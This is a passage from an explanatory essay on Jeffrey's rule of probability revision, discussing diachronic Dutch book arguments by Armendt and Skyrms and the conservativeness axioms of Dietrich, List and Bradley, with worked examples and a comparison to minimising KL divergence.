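2. Also before the look, you pay 0.015 for a side bet worth 0.05 if the cloth is green. This is fair because green has a probability of 0.30.
3. After the look, you sell the bettor a ticket like the first for 0.30, with a refund of 0.30 if the cloth isn't green.

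Each price is fair according to your opinions at the time. The fair price for a ticket with a refund is the chance of a sale given green, so the bettor doesn't need to know your new probability for green.

| | Cloth is green | Cloth isn't green |
|---|---|---|
| The two tickets together | −0.100 | 0 |
| Side bet | +0.035 | −0.015 |
| Total | −0.065 | −0.015 |

If your plan were to raise the conditional probability instead, the bettor would reverse the buying and selling of the tickets.

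Under a more complicated plan, you might lower your probability of a sale given green if your new probability for green is above 0.5, and raise it otherwise. The bettor can't tell beforehand which will happen, so the first ticket has to be limited to the case in which your probability for green ends up above 0.5. The argument then requires the extra assumption that, once you suppose the cloth is green, also supposing that your probability for green will be above 0.5 doesn't change how likely you now think a sale is.

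Armendt finds this plausible for most propositions. If a coin is fair, the chance of heads on the tenth toss is 1/2, whatever you will think about its fairness after the ninth. But he allows exceptions for propositions about your own beliefs, or about anything correlated with them. People who break Jeffrey's rule in these cases needn't lose money.

Armendt also considers plans that depend on some further factor and asks what that factor could plausibly be. Suppose, for example, that you plan to raise the chance of a sale given green from 0.4 to 0.6 if the seller seems eager. If you already think an eager seller makes a sale that likely, a ticket covering only that case costs 0.6 both before and after the change, so the bettor gains nothing. The argument counts against a departure from rigidity only if your earlier opinions gave no reason for it.

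Skyrms published another argument in 1987 that doesn't require opinions about your own future opinions. A bookmaker posts odds on the colour and flavour of a jellybean, looks at it in dim light and posts new odds, then hears its true colour and posts odds a third time. Skyrms assumes that the final odds depend only on the first odds and the announced colour. Suppose the bookmaker first gives cherry a probability of 0.8 if the bean is red, but changes this to 0.6 in dim light. If the announcement is "red", the final probability of cherry must be 0.8, since any other value would conflict with the bookmaker's original odds. A bettor can therefore buy a bet on cherry, conditional on red, for 0.6 in dim light and sell it back for 0.8 after the announcement. A side bet secures a profit if the bean isn't red. To avoid a sure loss, the bookmaker has to use Jeffrey's rule in dim light.

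Skyrms introduces the assumption about the final odds to ensure that the bookmaker has only seen the bean and not tasted it. If the bookmaker had smelled cherry in the dim light, the final odds should reflect the smell, and the assumption would be false. The assumption therefore requires the intermediate experience to be irrelevant to the flavour, given the colour. Armendt's assumption requires the same, as does the condition that makes Jeffrey's rule agree with conditioning on the evidence's arrival.

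This argument does support rigidity, because it connects opinions held at different times. A person could judge beforehand that a look at the cloth will be irrelevant to sales once the colour is known, and still change the conditional probabilities afterwards. The bets show what is wrong with planning to do that. But the argument can't show that the look is irrelevant. It also requires a plan and a known partition, so it doesn't apply to the listener who had never thought about how Gielgud's voice might sound and had no plan for a bettor to exploit.

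Some philosophers, including Levi by Skyrms's account, doubt that betting arguments show anything about changes of belief. Patrick Maher objected that a person would see the Dutch book coming and refuse to bet. In *A mistake in dynamic coherence arguments?* (1993), Skyrms denies that the classical arguments contain a formal mistake. In *Coherence*, he treats the cunning bettor as a dramatic device for showing that someone is committed to two prices for the same conditional bet. On this reading, a person who refuses to bet avoids the loss but still has two prices for the same bet.

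The betting arguments do little to solve the input problem. Skyrms also proved that in the jellybean game, a bookmaker who always follows Jeffrey's rule is safe from a Dutch book even if the dim light can lead to any colour probabilities above zero. Stronger restrictions, such as the reflection principle, apply only to people who have prior probabilities for the opinions they might come to hold.

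Skyrms describes a related approach in which you condition on the fact that your new probability for a proposition is, say, 0.9. This works only if you already think the proposition is 90% likely given that fact. The tea-leaf reader has no reason to think so. As Skyrms notes, this approach solves a slightly different problem from Jeffrey's, because it still makes a proposition certain, namely the one about your new probability.

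### Conservativeness

*Belief revision generalized* (Dietrich, List and Bradley, 2016) derives Jeffrey's rule from two axioms, without using bets or distances. It represents what you learn, the input, as the set of all distributions compatible with it. For the look by candlelight, this is every distribution with the new colour probabilities. The first axiom, responsiveness, requires your new distribution to belong to this set. The second, conservativeness, requires you to keep any conditional probability that the input does not constrain.

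Silence is difficult to define. Under one possible definition, an input is silent about a conditional probability if it allows that probability to have any value. Dietrich and colleagues prove that, under this definition, no rule for Jeffrey's kind of input can satisfy both axioms when there are at least three possibilities. For example, learning that green has probability 0.70 is silent about the probability of a sale given green (previously 0.4), the probability of a sale given some other colour (previously 0.63), and the probability that cloth is green given that it sells (previously 0.21). They can't all keep their old values, because keeping the first two raises the third to 0.60.

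They therefore use a stricter definition. An input is silent about the probability of A given B only if that probability can take any value while the probability of B and all probabilities conditional on "A and B", "B but not A" and "not B" stay fixed. By this definition, the input is silent about the chance of a sale given green, because changing that chance only moves probability between sold and unsold green cloth. It is not silent about the chance that sold cloth is green. If you hold the probability of a sale at 0.42 and the colours of unsold cloth fixed, making all sold cloth green raises the probability of green to 0.84, but the input fixes it at 0.70.

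In general, an input that consists of new marginals is silent, in this sense, only about probabilities conditional on a cell or on part of one. Conservativeness requires the new distribution to keep these conditional probabilities, and responsiveness requires it to have the new marginals. Jeffrey's rule then follows from the law of total probability, as it did in the derivation from rigidity.

Dietrich and colleagues apply the rule to an employer, Ann, who is deciding whether to hire Bob. She gives probability 0.4 to his being both competent and experienced, 0.4 to his being neither, and 0.1 to each of the other two combinations. She writes to ask whether he has experience. Learning that he does would raise her probability that he is competent from 0.5 to 0.8. His reply is badly written, a possibility she had never considered, and her probability that he is competent drops to 1/8. The reply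 also says that he has experience. If she uses Jeffrey's rule for the bad writing and then conditions on his experience, her probability that he is competent is 4/11, or about 0.36, and she doesn't hire him.

To treat the whole change as conditioning, we would have to suppose that Ann already had a probability for bad writing given each combination. Dietrich and colleagues object that this credits her with opinions she didn't have about a possibility she hadn't thought of. That is a good reason to want a rule like Jeffrey's. But the example assumes the figure of 1/8, and it also assumes that bad writing is no evidence about Bob's experience once Ann knows whether he is competent. If people who have had jobs tend to write better letters, that second assumption is false and the rule gives the wrong answer.

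For a single partition, then, conservativeness is the same condition as rigidity. It doesn't show that an experience has left the conditional probabilities unchanged, because someone has to decide what the input is before checking which probabilities it doesn't constrain. The axioms do explain why, if the input is only a set of new marginals, you should keep the chance of a sale given green and let the chance of green given a sale change. They also apply to other kinds of evidence. An earlier version of the paper, *A Joint Characterization of Belief Revision Rules*, uses the same two principles to derive Adams conditioning, the rule Bradley proposed for cases like Judy Benjamin's.

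These other cases separate conservativeness from minimum divergence.

| Evidence | Conservativeness | Minimising KL(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|
| New marginals for one partition | Jeffrey's rule | Jeffrey's rule |
| Judy's message that headquarters has a 3/4 chance if she is in Red | Blue stays at 0.5 | Blue rises to 0.533 |
| Probabilities of 0.8 for snow and 0.3 for a late train | Any table with these totals | "Snow and late" has probability 0.293 |

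Judy's message gives only the new odds between the two Red areas, which are compatible with any probability that she is in Red, but minimising relative entropy changes that probability. Someone who accepts conservativeness therefore has a reason to follow Jeffrey's rule and reject the general principle of minimising KL(Q‖P). In the snow and train example, no conditional probability in the table can change on its own, because that would change one of the two totals. The axiom therefore adds no constraint beyond the totals, and arriving at a definite table requires either a judgement about how snow and delays are connected or a choice of divergence.
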